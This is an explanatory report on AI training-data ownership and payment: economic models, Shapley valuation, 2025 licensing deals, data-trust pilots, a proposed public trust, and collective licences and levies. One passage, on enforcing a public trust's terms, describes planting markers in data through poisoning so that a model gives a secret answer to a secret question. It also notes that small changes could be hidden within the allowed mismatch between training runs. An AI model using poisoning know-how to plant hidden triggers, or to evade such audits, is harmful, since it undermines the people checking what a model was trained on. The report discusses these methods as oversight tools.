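In the model, firms that own data use all of it because they place no weight on their customers' privacy. They sell little of it because a rival that learns from the data may replace them. Being replaced hurts the firm but not society, since another firm takes over the product. Consumers who own their data don't have this fear, so they sell to several firms and hold back only what they want to keep private. They still sell slightly less than a social planner would like because firms with market power pay too little for data. The American Economic Association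 (2020) gives a similar result from the published version, in which firms sell competitors a quarter of what consumers would sell.

These numbers depend on several assumptions. A firm that sells all of a product's data faces an added risk of failure that would, on its own, give it an expected life of five years. Sharing all of a person's data with every firm harms her as much as losing 10 percent of her consumption. Data makes up about 5 percent of the economy. Jones and Tonetti call the exercise a numerical example and do not claim that it measures the US economy. When they varied the first two assumptions widely, consumer ownership usually did better than firm ownership, and where firm ownership did better, the difference was under 1 percent.

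Other assumptions matter more for training data. According to the Coase theorem, who owns the data first should make no difference if people can bargain freely, because they will trade until the data reaches its best use. Ownership matters in Jones and Tonetti's model because they assume that consumers cannot promise to sell to only one firm. Publishers can make that promise in a contract, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's deal with OpenAI as exclusive, though most licences they examined are not. *Consumers should own their data* describes an intermediary that collects and resells everyone's data without making a profit. The model leaves out the work of finding owners, which can take months for an old photograph. It also treats data as a free by-product of consumption, whereas someone has to pay a reporter to write a news article.

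The model therefore fits chatbot conversations better than newspapers. A user who owned her ChatGPT history could sell it to Anthropic or to a new company, while OpenAI has little reason to supply its competitors. The data would still have to be useful to the buyer. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous?* objects that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. One carmaker's camera footage may be of little use to another whose cars have different sensors, which would reduce the gains from sharing.

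A newer model gives less clear support to consumer ownership. In *Privacy for Sale*, Dworczak, Perego and Veldkamp (2026) study a shop with no competitors that can sell its customers' data, for example to an advertiser. They compare unrestricted sale, a ban, and a market in which the shop can make binding promises about privacy. Each of the three can be the best rule for all consumers. Under unrestricted sale, the shop may cut its prices to attract customers whose data it can sell, so a ban can make the product more expensive. The discount more than compensates the customers who most want the product if they mind the use of their data least, but it does not make up for their loss if they mind it most. With binding promises, the shop can offer a cheap version that allows data sales and a private version that costs more. Dworczak and colleagues call this market an imperfect but robust compromise,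 because it never leaves everyone worse off than another rule would but lets the shop charge extra for privacy.

### What is one contribution worth?

An owner who wants to sell a dataset has to set a price, but the dataset's value to a developer depends on what else the developer has. Suppose a local newspaper, a website that reprints most of its stories, and a medical publisher each offer their archives. Training on either the newspaper's archive or the reprints alone would earn the developer $60,000, but training on both would earn only $66,000 because they are nearly the same. The medical archive adds $40,000 whatever else the developer has, so all three are worth $106,000.

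The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953, is a standard way to divide such a total. It imagines the owners arriving one at a time, records how much each adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. With three owners there are six orders (amounts in thousands of dollars):

| Order of arrival | Newspaper | Reprint site | Medical publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
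| Newspaper, reprints, medical | 60 | 6 | 40 |
| Newspaper, medical, reprints | 60 | 6 | 40 |
| Medical, newspaper, reprints | 60 | 6 | 40 |
| Reprints, newspaper, medical | 6 | 60 | 40 |
| Reprints, medical, newspaper | 6 | 60 | 40 |
| Medical, reprints, newspaper | 6 | 60 | 40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 33 | 33 | 40 |

In general, for n owners, owner i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

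where S runs through every group of owners that leaves out i, |S| is the size of the group, and v is what the developer earns from a group's data. The second bracket is what owner i adds to the group, and the first is the share of orders in which exactly that group arrives before i.

The newspaper gets $33,000 for an archive that would be worth $60,000 if nobody had reprinted it. It would probably get even less in a market, because once the developer has the reprints, the archive adds only $6,000 and the developer can refuse any higher price. The reprint site is in the same position. The developer would pay the three owners at most $52,000 in total and keep the other $54,000.

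The formula also rewards cheating. If the newspaper registers a second account and uploads the same archive again, its two accounts together receive $42,000 and the reprint site's share falls to $24,000, even though the second upload adds nothing useful to the corpus. Anyone who pays by Shapley value therefore has to detect copies first. They also have to decide whether the newspaper, which did the reporting, deserves more than the site that copied it, because the formula treats them alike.

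Computing these values exactly is infeasible for a frontier model, because finding v for each group of owners means training a model on that group's data. Three owners form seven groups, but thirty form more than a billion. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call attribution computationally intractable when a model trains on millions of sources.

Researchers can greatly reduce the computation by sampling some of the orders, training smaller models, or estimating from the training calculations how much each example changed the result. But a dataset that helps a small model may add nothing to a large one, and the effect of a single article is likely to be smaller than the random difference between two training runs on the same corpus. Someone also has to define v. It could be revenue, a test score or the quality of medical answers, and each choice would favour different owners. Estimates for ten large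 collections are more realistic, so these methods may help to divide money between a newspaper group and a medical publisher long before they can be used to value a single reporter's article.

### What developers pay in 2026

Developers do buy data, mostly from companies that already control a large collection. The sellers include news groups, online forums, academic publishers, stock image libraries and health data companies. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Apple and Anthropic are among the buyers. Most contracts are private. The list that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas published in August 2026 relies on announcements, company filings and news reports, and covers deals up to 2025:

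| Seller and buyer | Data | Reported price | Creators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp to OpenAI | News archive and new articles | Over $250 million for five years, partly in OpenAI credits | None |
| Reddit to Google | Users' posts | About $60 million a year | None |
| The New York Times to Amazon | News, recipes and sport | $20–25 million a year | None |
| Wiley to Anthropic, Amazon and Perplexity | Scientific publications | $23 million | None |
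| HarperCollins to Microsoft | Non-fiction books | $5,000 a title | Half |
| Le Monde to OpenAI and Perplexity | News | Not public | A quarter of revenue, to journalists |
| Freepik to unnamed developers | Stock images | 2–4 cents an image | None |
| Video makers to OpenAI and Meta | Unpublished footage | $1–4 a minute | Paid directly |

These prices are hard to compare because a developer that pays News Corp also gets new articles and the right to use them in answers, while Freepik sells images in bulk. But the prices fit the reasoning about duplicates. Unpublished footage has few substitutes, and its maker can sell it by the minute, while a stock photograph of an office has many close substitutes.

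Individuals do best where a buyer can identify the work and its maker. Seven of the 24 deals paid the original creators, but this count is a rough guide because the 24 include corporate acquisitions, a free web archive and the Bartz settlement, and the creators' pay is unclear or partial in several others. Reddit better illustrates the difficulty of paying individuals. If 100 million users equally shared the $60 million from Google, each would receive 60 cents a year, which might be less than the cost of sending the payment.

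New companies hope to make such payments practical. SignSplit, which launched in October 2026 with $400 million in funding and a valuation of $1 billion, lets people attach terms of use to their voice, likeness or work, or add data to a shared pool. *Signed data pioneer SignSplit launches with $400M to help everyone get paid* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company will pay contributors according to how often developers use their data. Counting uses is much easier than measuring what a dataset added to a model, but a file that duplicates a hundred others would earn as much as an equally used file that taught the model something new. SignSplit's funding is not yet evidence that contributors will earn much.

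### Holdouts, weak sellers and relatives

Property gives every owner a veto, so the more owners a project needs permission from, the more likely it is to be blocked. If it needs permission from 1,000 people and each is independently 99 percent likely to agree, the chance that all of them do is about one in 23,000. Economists call this an anticommons, where a valuable resource goes to waste because too many people can block its use. Some owners refuse on principle, some hold out for more money, and others have died or cannot be found.

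Training rarely needs every owner's consent, though. A developer with a million novels can drop the one whose author refuses. Vetoes do more damage when the data must be complete, as in a registry of a rare disease, or when one item has several owners. If the reporter, the photographer and the patient each had to approve the hospital article, any of them could keep it out of every corpus. For ordinary text, the larger problem is the work of finding and paying so many people, which pooled licensing tries to reduce.

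An author cannot block a model by withholding her book because the developer can replace it, and for the same reason she cannot charge much for it. An advocate of property rights who promises both that no single owner will hold up progress and that ordinary contributors will earn a good income has to explain where the income will come from. It could come from owners bargaining together, but then the group can refuse to license its work, which brings back the holdout problem.

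Weak sellers may also sign their rights away. Reddit's users let the company license their posts when they accepted its terms, and a reporter's employer often owns her articles from the start. If the law gave users ownership, platforms could ask for it in the next update to their terms. Hawley's bill is meant to prevent this. Consent would not count if a company demanded it as a condition of using a product and took more data than the product reasonably needed. A company would also have to name, separately from its privacy policy, each third party that would receive the data, and it could not make people give up the right to sue as a group.

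These limits would stop a chatbot company from requiring users to donate their conversations for training. They would also restrict the common exchange of a free service for data. The company might start charging, or pay users who agree to share their data, and Dworczak and colleagues' model suggests that some customers would be worse off after the change. The bill would do less for the reporter, because her employer's ownership of the article would not depend on a website's terms. Le Monde's journalists got their quarter of the AI revenue through union pressure, without first owning what they had written.

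Even a well-paid, well-informed seller can harm someone outside the deal. Suppose the patient in the hospital article has a hereditary illness and sells her medical records to an AI company. Losing that privacy bothers her as much as losing $10. Full disclosure of her brother's condition would bother him as much as losing $200, and her records reveal half of what the company wants to know about him, so he loses $100. The company values complete information about either of them at $50, so it gains $50 worth of information about her and $25 worth about him. Any price between $10 and $75 benefits both the company and the patient, but the brother, who was never asked, loses enough that the three of them together are $35 worse off.

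Economists call this a data externality. Her sale also lowers the price at which her brother would sell, because he has less privacy left to protect, so low prices for personal data don't show that people care little about their privacy. In a model of such markets, the economist Ichihashi found that a firm buying consumers' data collects at least as much information as would be efficient. Jones and Tonetti worry instead that data will be shared too little. A company may collect too much about the brother and still refuse to share useful scans with other hospitals.

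Hawley's bill might give the brother a claim if a model generated his personal data, but by then the company would have learned about his condition. Letting him veto his sister's sale would protect him but make him another holdout, and she may have good reasons to want her records used in research. Someone who managed the whole family's records could weigh her reasons against his loss, provided the law required that person to act for both of them.

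## What is a data trust, and what did the pilots show?

A trust lets one person manage something on another's behalf, under a duty that a court can enforce. English courts developed it in the Middle Ages, and the usual example is a knight who transferred his land to a friend before leaving on crusade. If the friend refused to give it back, the ordinary courts could not help, because the friend was now the legal owner. A separate court, the court of equity, began to make such owners keep their promises.

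The settlor sets up a trust, the trustee holds and manages its assets, and the beneficiary benefits from them. One person can be both settlor and beneficiary. For instance, the patient in the hospital article and her brother might place rights over their medical records in trust for themselves and appoint a solicitor as trustee.

The solicitor would owe them a duty of loyalty, which is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. She could charge a fee, but she could not let her own interests conflict with theirs. If she owned shares in an AI company and licensed the records to it without telling them, she would breach her duty even if the price was fair. If they took her to court, she would have to show that she had acted properly.

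### Bottom-up data trusts

Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, proposed trusts of this kind for personal data. They call them "bottom-up" because people would choose to join. Members would place their legal rights over their data in the trust, and the data itself could stay where it was. Under the GDPR, those rights include getting a copy of one's data, moving it to another service and, in some cases, having it erased. People seldom use these rights. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations reported never receiving a request for a copy, although the right had existed for over fifteen years.

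A trustee would use these rights on behalf of all the members. Suppose 50,000 users of a chatbot join a trust whose terms forbid training on health questions. The trustee could ask the company to accept that rule and threaten to request erasure of all 50,000 histories if it refused, whereas one user who made the same threat would probably get a standard reply. The trustee could also move copies of the histories to a competitor that accepted the terms.

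The trustee has to be independent of the company. The American law professor Jack Balkin had suggested that online companies themselves accept some fiduciary duties (duties of loyalty like a trustee's) towards their users. Delacroix and Lawrence object that a company cannot be completely loyal to its users while it has to make money from their data for shareholders. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes.

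Delacroix and Lawrence want many trusts, so that people can choose one that suits them and switch if they change their minds. One trust might open its members' records to medical researchers, while another might sell access for the best price or refuse most requests. Lawmakers could still set limits for all of them, for example by requiring every trust to share certain health data. Delacroix and Lawrence expect many people to take little interest, which would leave the benefits to those who already understand the risks. To address this, they consider enrolling everyone in a publicly funded default trust, as some countries do with pensions, but they warn that this is paternalistic and that opting out would have to stay very easy.

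Leaving a trust is harder than joining one. A departing member would take back her rights or move them to another trust, but some data concerns several people. If a family shares a smart speaker and one person leaves the trust, it may be impossible to separate her recordings from the others'. Delacroix and Lawrence would have each trust write its own rules for this. Leaving would not by itself remove anything from a model that had already been trained on the data.

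The rights also have gaps that matter for AI training. The right to move data covers only what a person provided to a company, and only if the company relies on her consent or a contract. A developer that relies on legitimate interest isn't bound by it, and can sometimes refuse erasure too. A trustee would therefore have more power over what users typed into a chatbot than over text from the web, such as the patient's quotation in the newspaper.

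For genetic data, Delacroix and Lawrence suggest a family trust, in which someone places rights over her genome in trust for her children or other relatives. That would give the patient's brother a say in what happens to her records, but it would also give the trustee two beneficiaries who disagree. Duncan (2023) notes in *Data protection beyond data rights* that conflicts between beneficiaries of financial trusts expose trustees to legal claims and lead to worse decisions. A trustee who fears a claim from either side may find it safest to license nothing.

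### Cooperatives

The members of a data cooperative own and run it, usually with one vote each. Driver's Seat, for example, is a cooperative of American ride-share and delivery drivers who pool data from their work to see when and where they earn the most. The cooperative also sells information about traffic patterns to local governments. Salus Coop, founded in Barcelona in 2017, lets members share health data for non-commercial research.

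A cooperative suits people who have the time and desire to make decisions themselves, while a trust suits people who would rather delegate them. A trust also gives people a stronger legal claim if the trustee fails in their duties. The two can overlap, because the terms of a trust may require the trustee to consult the members before every deal. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) treats trusts, cooperatives and ordinary contracts as separate tools, and recommends choosing between them case by case.

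Cooperatives also need enough income to operate. Duncan points out that some compete with companies that pay workers less and use customers' data in ways that members might not accept. Eva, a cooperative in Montreal, competes with the large platforms for rides and deliveries. A cooperative that licensed training data would have a similar problem if it turned down deals that a commercial data broker would accept.

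### Can anyone hold data in trust?

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, ran the first three pilots and commissioned a legal report on them. The report concluded that a data trust could not be a trust in the legal sense. *Structure of a data trust*, a summary by the law firm Mills & Reeve, gives two reasons. A trust needs property, and English law does not recognise data as property. Trustees must also act in the beneficiaries' best interests, which is awkward for the trusts the ODI had in mind, because their trustees would have to consider the organisations that supply the data, those that use it and other people affected by its use.

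English cases support the first point. In the 1970s a court decided that the confidential contents of an exam paper were not property. In a 2014 case about a database of magazine subscribers, an appeal judge wrote that the law treats a storage medium and the rights that information gives rise to as property, but has never treated the information itself as property.

Delacroix and Lawrence reply that a trustee holds a right, whatever the right concerns. For example, people commonly hold bank accounts in trust, although an account is only a right to be paid by the bank. In a dispute between the boxing promoters Don King and Frank Warren, the English courts accepted a trust over contracts that the holder could not transfer. Ben McFarlane, a law professor at Oxford, made a similar argument about GDPR rights on the Oxford Law Blogs in 2019.

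This answers the property objection well, but it does not show that a trustee could exercise the rights. The GDPR lets people appoint a non-profit to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, but the provision does not mention access, portability or erasure. Delacroix and Lawrence concluded that lawmakers would have to act before a trustee could exercise those rights.

The EU's Data Governance Act, which took effect in September 2023, did not fill this gap. It regulates intermediaries, which are companies that connect people with users of their data, and non-profits that collect data for the public good. Intermediaries may pool people's data and negotiate terms for the group, and they must act in the best interests of the people the data describes, much as a trustee must. But Duncan reported in 2023 that neither the Act nor the GDPR allowed people to delegate their rights. An intermediary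 could help 50,000 members send their own erasure requests, but could not send them on its own authority.

The UK has since changed its property law. English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property: things in possession, which are physical objects such as a bicycle, and things in action, which are rights enforceable in court, such as a debt. Under the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, a thing can be property even if it is neither. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* explains that lawmakers had crypto-tokens, and potentially other assets, in mind.

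The Act removes one argument against treating data as property, but it does not make data property. Courts still decide what qualifies, and McCay's *Digital assets, personal property and categorisation* finds the scope of the new category undefined. IRIS Merlin, a European legal database, lists exclusive control and rivalrousness among the features that courts look for. A crypto-token has both, because its owner no longer has it once she spends it. A text corpus is not rivalrous, so it would probably fail the test. The Act also does not extend to Scotland, where one of the later pilots was based.

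US law is less favourable. The legal scholar João Marinotti argues that American trust law does not allow general data trusts, because "data" covers things as different as trade secrets and personal information, and courts have not settled which of them can be trust property. He adds that if a legislature has to step in, it should compare trusts with the other new arrangements it could create. Data Trusts Initiative (2021), a working paper from a Cambridge research programme, gives a more hopeful view of the organisational form, because a Delaware statute lets founders decide how a trust will work and which duties its trustees will have. But that flexibility is of limited use without rights to put in the trust, and federal law gives Americans few rights over personal data.

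Copyright avoids most of this difficulty because owners already routinely place it in trust. Fifty local newspapers could put the training rights to their archives in a trust now, even without the 2025 Act, but the patient could not do the same with her rights over the hospital article. The legal obstacles are therefore greatest for the people Delacroix and Lawrence most wanted to help.

### The Open Data Institute's three pilots

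Two government bodies funded the three pilots, which ran from December 2018 to 31 March 2019. The ODI defined a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data", which is broader than the legal definition of a trust. Alex Blandford, who worked on the project, described the pilots as "alphas", early versions for testing an idea.

The wildlife pilot was the closest of the three to AI training. The ODI worked with the Zoological Society of London and WILDLABS, a conservation technology network, on sharing video and sound recordings from the wild. The long-term aim was to reduce illegal trade in animals. Researchers had collected the recordings for their own studies, and software developers wanted them to build tools. The ODI concluded that a trustee with legal liabilities could help when the parties' interests conflict in this way. WILDLABS wanted to set up a trust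 but still had to find the money.

For the food waste pilot, the ODI worked with WRAP, a British non-profit, on sharing data that tracks wasted food. Lawyers who advised on this pilot and the wildlife one found that the two differed so much in aims, scale and participants that each would need its own structure and rules. Two years later, the Food Standards Agency's *Food Data Trust* (2021) was still comparing possible corporate structures for a food data trust.

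The third pilot, in the London borough of Greenwich, covered two kinds of data. The first was commercially sensitive information from charging companies, car clubs and parking sensors about parking spaces and charging points for electric cars. The second was energy use in social housing with a shared heating system. The pilot led to recommendations for designing a London data trust.

The pilots stopped because their funding covered a fixed period of research. Out-Law, a news service run by a law firm that advised on two of the pilots, reported in 2019 that the ODI found UK trust law "inappropriate" for data trusts and recommended work on corporate structures. The ODI also reported "huge demand" for data trusts, but this came from organisations interested in exploring the idea, which is a much smaller commitment than handing over control of their data.

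### Sidewalk Toronto

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, planned to build a new neighbourhood on Toronto's waterfront with sensors and cameras throughout. People worried about surveillance, and in 2018 the company proposed a "civic data trust" to govern what the sensors collected. The plan was to remove identifying details at source and put a public authority in charge of the data.

The company abandoned the development in 2020, before any such trust existed. It blamed economic uncertainty, though local opposition may have mattered more. According to the Data Trusts Initiative, the design did not address residents' concerns about consent and oversight. People walking through the neighbourhood could not have chosen between trusts or opted out of this one, so the design lacked most of what Delacroix and Lawrence had proposed. It was closer to a privacy policy with an outside supervisor,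 and the project's collapse is weak evidence about trusts that people join voluntarily.

### Brixham and Born in Scotland

In March 2022 the Data Trusts Initiative announced two pilots that followed the bottom-up idea more closely (Gardner, 2022). Two architects led the pilot in Brixham, a small fishing town in Devon, where residents would decide together how to use local data for purposes such as health, planning and the environment.

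The Born in Scotland project concerned more sensitive data, the medical, administrative and social records of pregnant women and their children. It planned to build a trust around the pilot stage of a study that uses these records to follow children from before birth. Jessica Bell of the University of Warwick led the project, with colleagues from the University of Edinburgh and a charity for young people's health. Children in such a study are enrolled by their mothers before they can agree to it themselves, and the records may remain useful for decades. The organisers wanted the trust to give participants, including young people, a say in how researchers use the data.

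Gardner's announcement describes these plans and a programme of advice and workshops. It gives no membership figures and no date for either trust to begin making decisions about data. The McGovern Foundation supported these pilots, so they too depended on outside money.

Most of the arrangements that have lasted are looser and operate inside institutions that already hold data. Duncan gives the working example of the Johns Hopkins Medicine Data Trust, which governs how an American hospital network shares information internally and with outside partners. UK Biobank manages health data from 500,000 volunteers for research. The ODI counts it as independent stewardship with fiduciary duties, but it is a charitable company, and its participants have not placed their data rights in a trust.

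### The survey and the legal review

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental body, commissioned a broader study, *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts* (2021). Its survey received 45 responses, 22 from people building or running data projects and 23 from other experts. Nearly three quarters of the respondents worked in Europe.

The researchers listed six functions of a data trust, such as pooling data, negotiating its use and appointing expert trustees. Seven projects reported having all six, but the researchers excluded every one, so the survey found no complete data trust. One project had given no name, two were not yet active, two made technology for other people's trusts, and one did not want to be called a data trust. The seventh, Worker Info Exchange, collects data on behalf of gig workers. There was no clear evidence that it had trustees with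 a duty to those workers, and it agreed that it did not meet the definition.

Trustees were the element most often missing from the projects. Only one respondent had looked into using trust law, and most projects were companies, foundations or non-profits. Half had 1,000 members or fewer, and 80 percent were less than five years old or not yet running. Most relied on grants, public money or investment, while about a quarter earned income from fees or sales. Many respondents were still optimistic about data trusts, although people are likely to be optimistic about an idea they work on. Some of the experts were impatient, and one comment described the concept as "somewhat of a fantasy".

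A companion legal review of 11 jurisdictions found that a data trust needs enforceable rights over data, rules that make sharing practical, and trustees whom a court can hold to their duties. Few places had all of these. Canada, Australia and South Korea had good digital infrastructure but gave people no clear right to move their data between services. Kenya and South Africa have trusts in their law but use them less widely than England does. Quebec allows a trustee to manage pooled data rights even though its private law is not based on English law. Other countries could therefore adopt the idea, but they would probably need to write new rules.

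### What small pilots can show about frontier training

These projects tested the early steps of setting up a trust, but they were too small to test bargaining with a frontier developer. If a chatbot has 100 million users, a trust with 1,000 members represents one in 100,000 of them, and the developer would hardly notice if they all withdrew. A small trust might still have bargaining power if its data is hard to replace. For example, a medical AI company might accept strict terms to get birth records linked to decades of health data.

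The published accounts of these pilots do not mention any frontier developer receiving data from a trust or being refused it. We therefore cannot learn from them whether a large laboratory would accept a trustee's terms, or whether the trustee would notice if the laboratory broke them.

### A public trust for training data

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) knew of no existing effort to build a data trust for AI training when they proposed a national one in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*. A public body would scrape the web, clean and document the data, and license it to commercial developers for a share of the revenue from their models. The money would go to funds that support people whose work the models use, such as artists. The public body would also collect the human ratings used in post-training.

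This reverses the bottom-up approach. The beneficiary would be the public, and nobody would have to join for the trust to start work. Chan and colleagues consider asking users to transfer their data from companies such as Google and Meta, but also suggest that the government could require the transfer. The patient in the hospital article might find her words in the public corpus without having chosen the trustee. She would benefit from the trust's bargaining power, but would have less control than in a trust she had chosen.

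The trustees could set conditions as well as prices. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers might have to accept audits, or limit how fast customers can generate text, to keep them from flooding the web with it. The trust could also pay for data that makes models safer and give it away, since a company that pays for such data on its own may fall behind competitors that don't.

None of this would work if developers could take the trust's data and quietly add their own. Chan and colleagues thought a ban on scraping was infeasible, partly because researchers and archives also scrape. They proposed to check three things instead:

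| What the trust has to establish | Proposed check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer used the trust's data | Hide markers in the data that teach the model a secret answer to a secret question | The developer can train on the trust's data and its own |
| It used no other data | Have the developer save the model at intervals during training, then repeat some intervals and compare the results | Expensive, requires access to the weights, and has no proven security against forged records |
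| The model on sale is the one the trust checked | Have the cloud company compare a digital fingerprint of the weights before it runs the model | A developer with its own data centre does not need a cloud company |

The markers are a benign use of data poisoning, in which someone alters a few training examples to teach a model a particular response. In one experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, changing 0.01 percent of a set of captioned images was enough to make a model give a chosen caption for a chosen picture. They say it is unclear whether any method could plant such markers reliably without developers finding them or the model performing worse.

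In the second check, the trust repeats a random sample of the training. Suppose a developer saves its model 1,000 times at equal intervals, and the trust repeats 20 of those intervals, chosen at random. If the developer used hidden data in 100 intervals, the trust has about an 88 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. If the developer used hidden data in only five, the chance falls to about 10 percent. The trust has to repeat 2 percent of the training, which would cost $10 million for a model that cost $500 million to train. Hardware introduces small random differences between runs, so the trust has to allow some mismatch, and a developer could try to hide small changes within that allowance.

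These checks assume that the developer has agreed to use only the trust's data. Chan and colleagues consider three ways to get that agreement. A certificate, like a Fair Trade label, could attract customers, but only if enough of them cared about it to cover the extra cost. Developers might also want the trust's data because it would save them work and reduce their legal risk. Most web pages come with no licence, so a trust with the power to license them could offer developers permission they cannot otherwise get for so many works at once. In the US, that permission would be worth much less if the appeals courts decide that training is fair use.

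The remaining way is regulation, such as a law requiring the trust's authorisation for any commercial model trained on scraped data. Chan and colleagues think some regulation is likely to be necessary. To bind a large laboratory, the trust would need this law, the power to license works it does not own, access to the laboratory's training records and weights, and engineers who can check them. It would also need independence from companies and politicians, for which Chan and colleagues suggest central banks as a model. They warn that a government might otherwise press the trust to release private data for an intelligence agency's model.

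The trust's position has probably weakened over time. Chan and colleagues argued for starting early because developers would need less human data as models got better at generating training data. Developers also hold copies of much of the public web, and Common Crawl provides more for free. A national trust would have trouble enforcing its terms on developers that train abroad, unless the law also covered models sold in the country. A legislature willing to pass such a law could instead charge developers a share of their revenue directly, without having to prove which data they used.

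## How would collective licensing or a levy work?

A radio station that plays thousands of different songs a month cannot negotiate with every songwriter, so it buys one licence from a collective management organisation, or collecting society. The society represents many owners, charges a fee and divides the money among them. French songwriters set one up in 1851, and other societies now collect fees for photocopied textbooks and cable television. AI developers have the same problem with far more works. A society could license the local newspaper's hospital article and a few million others in one contract with the developer.

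### From a voluntary licence to a levy

In a voluntary scheme, a collecting society can license only the works of owners who have joined. An extended licence starts the same way, but the law then applies it to owners of similar works who never joined, unless they opt out. Under a compulsory licence, owners cannot opt out, and any developer may use the works if it pays a fee set by a public body. A levy has the weakest connection to individual works, because the law permits the use and charges for something easier to observe. West Germany introduced a levy on tape recorders in 1965 because no society could find out who was copying which records at home.

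| Scheme | Work of owners who never joined | Who sets the price | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary licence | Stays out | The society and the developer | For members, a separate say over price and terms |
| Extended licence | Comes in unless the owner leaves | The society and the developer | The protection of doing nothing |
| Compulsory licence | Comes in | A public body | The right to refuse |
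| Levy | Comes in | The legislature | The right to refuse, and usually any link between payment and use |

Lawmakers can also require owners to license through a collecting society but let the society refuse a developer. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, an analysis of EU law, points out that under a compulsory licence neither the owners nor the society can refuse.

### Voluntary licences in Britain, Sweden and the US

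The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells British schools and businesses licences to copy from books and magazines. It planned to launch a generative AI training licence in the third quarter of 2025, mainly for authors and publishers who cannot negotiate their own deals. In evidence to the UK Parliament, the CLA's Serena Dederding described a text-only licence covering training, fine-tuning and retrieval, and gave a looser target of "the next year". In 2026, Wolters Kluwer still listed the licence as announced and named no developer that had bought it. A developer that trains in California may not need a British licence because the training happens outside the UK, which is also why Getty had to drop its training claim in London.

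Sweden got further, on a small scale. In September 2025 the music society STIM licensed Songfox, a Stockholm startup whose customers generate songs. STIM signed on behalf of its 100,000 members (Desmarais, 2025), but the licence covers only some of their music. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Sweden's STIM has launched the world's first AI license*, STIM began with two startups and "a deliberately limited repertoire", and called the exercise a stress test. Licensees pay a mixture of fees and revenue shares, and songwriters also receive an upfront payment when a developer trains on their work (Euronews, *Swedish music rights group signs licensing agreement with AI company*).

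STIM divides the revenue using software from a company called Sureel. CISAC, the international federation of societies like STIM, describes the software in *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence* as tracing each generated song back to the human works that influenced it. Constantin and colleagues consider payment by attribution impractical at scale, but it is more plausible for a limited catalogue of songs than for a web corpus.

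The RSL Collective, an American non-profit, has a standard called Really Simple Licensing that lets a website attach terms to its pages in a form crawlers can read. The newspaper could allow search engines to index the hospital article but charge for training on it or summarising it. The RSL Collective's *written evidence (AIC0023)* to the UK Parliament presents this distinction as an improvement on blanket opt-outs. Publishers can set terms individually or let the Collective license for them, and RSL Collective's *Collective Licensing for AI Companies* offers developers standard contracts for its members' content. About 1,500 media organisations, including Yahoo and the Associated Press, have endorsed the standard, according to Press Gazette.

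Those endorsements come from the sellers' side. *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news* (Veseling, 2026) reports that RSL sees "a $100 billion opportunity for publishers", but its size depends on whether developers agree to pay. A crawler can read a price and ignore it, as some already ignore robots.txt, and a developer that expects to win on fair use has little reason to sign a license.

A 2025 EU survey of governments found that collecting societies still rarely licensed works for AI training, according to Wolters Kluwer. In March 2026, the European Parliament called for voluntary collective agreements in each creative sector, with help from the EU's intellectual property office. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* says that GPT-NL, a Dutch language model trained on licensed text, has "reinvented a levy by contract", but that a contract cannot oblige the large commercial developers,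 who earn most of the money, to take part.

### Extended licences and Spain's failed decree

Nordic countries have used extended licences since the 1960s, at first so that broadcasters could play music without checking whether every composer belonged to the society. If a society represents 60,000 of a country's 100,000 illustrators, its contract with a developer would cover all 100,000 except those who opt out. The developer gets a nearly complete catalogue, and the 40,000 non-members are entitled to payment on the same terms as members.

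The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets member states authorise such licences where asking each owner would be impractical. The society must represent a good share of owners, treat non-members the same as members, publicise the scheme and let any owner opt out at any time. Each licence covers only uses in the country that authorises it, which is inconvenient for a developer with data centres in several countries.

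Spain's culture ministry published a draft decree in November 2024 that would have let societies grant extended licences for training general-purpose AI models. It withdrew the draft in January 2025 after objections from creators' groups, whose main complaint was about permission, not payment. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* cites an ad hoc Spanish survey in which authors preferred keeping their works away from AI developers to being paid. An ad hoc survey can't establish what most authors think, but the result is consistent with the reaction to the decree.

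The U.S. Copyright Office recommended letting the voluntary licensing market develop, and considering extended collective licensing for particular kinds of work if that market failed.

### India's compulsory licence

India's proposal goes further than any of these. In December 2025 a committee appointed by the country's industry department, DPIIT, published a working paper called *One Nation One License One Payment*. The committee considered voluntary and extended licensing but rejected both, according to AI Spectrum India's *DPIIT publishes first part of working paper on AI-copyright interface*. Under its plan, developers could train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access, and owners could not opt out. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) called the plan probably the most comprehensive attempt by any government to arrange payment for training.

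*Comments on Working Paper on Generative AI and Copyright*, from the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation at an Indian law school, describes how one scheme would work. A developer with a commercial product would pay a percentage of its revenue to a new body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training. The developer would also file a form describing its training data, and the Collective would use the form to divide the money between kinds of work, such as music and film. One society for each kind would then pay the owners who had registered, whether or not they were members of the society. A committee made up mostly of government nominees would set the percentage and review it every three years. The obligation would also apply to models that developers have already trained.

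According to the European Commission's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), the percentage would apply to worldwide revenue, and payment would start only when a developer commercialised its system. At a rate of 1 percent, a developer earning $50 billion worldwide, including $1 billion from India, would owe $500 million, half of its Indian revenue. If ten countries adopted the same rule, it would owe 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. CCIA (2026), an American technology trade group, objects that this is in effect a digital services tax on US companies.

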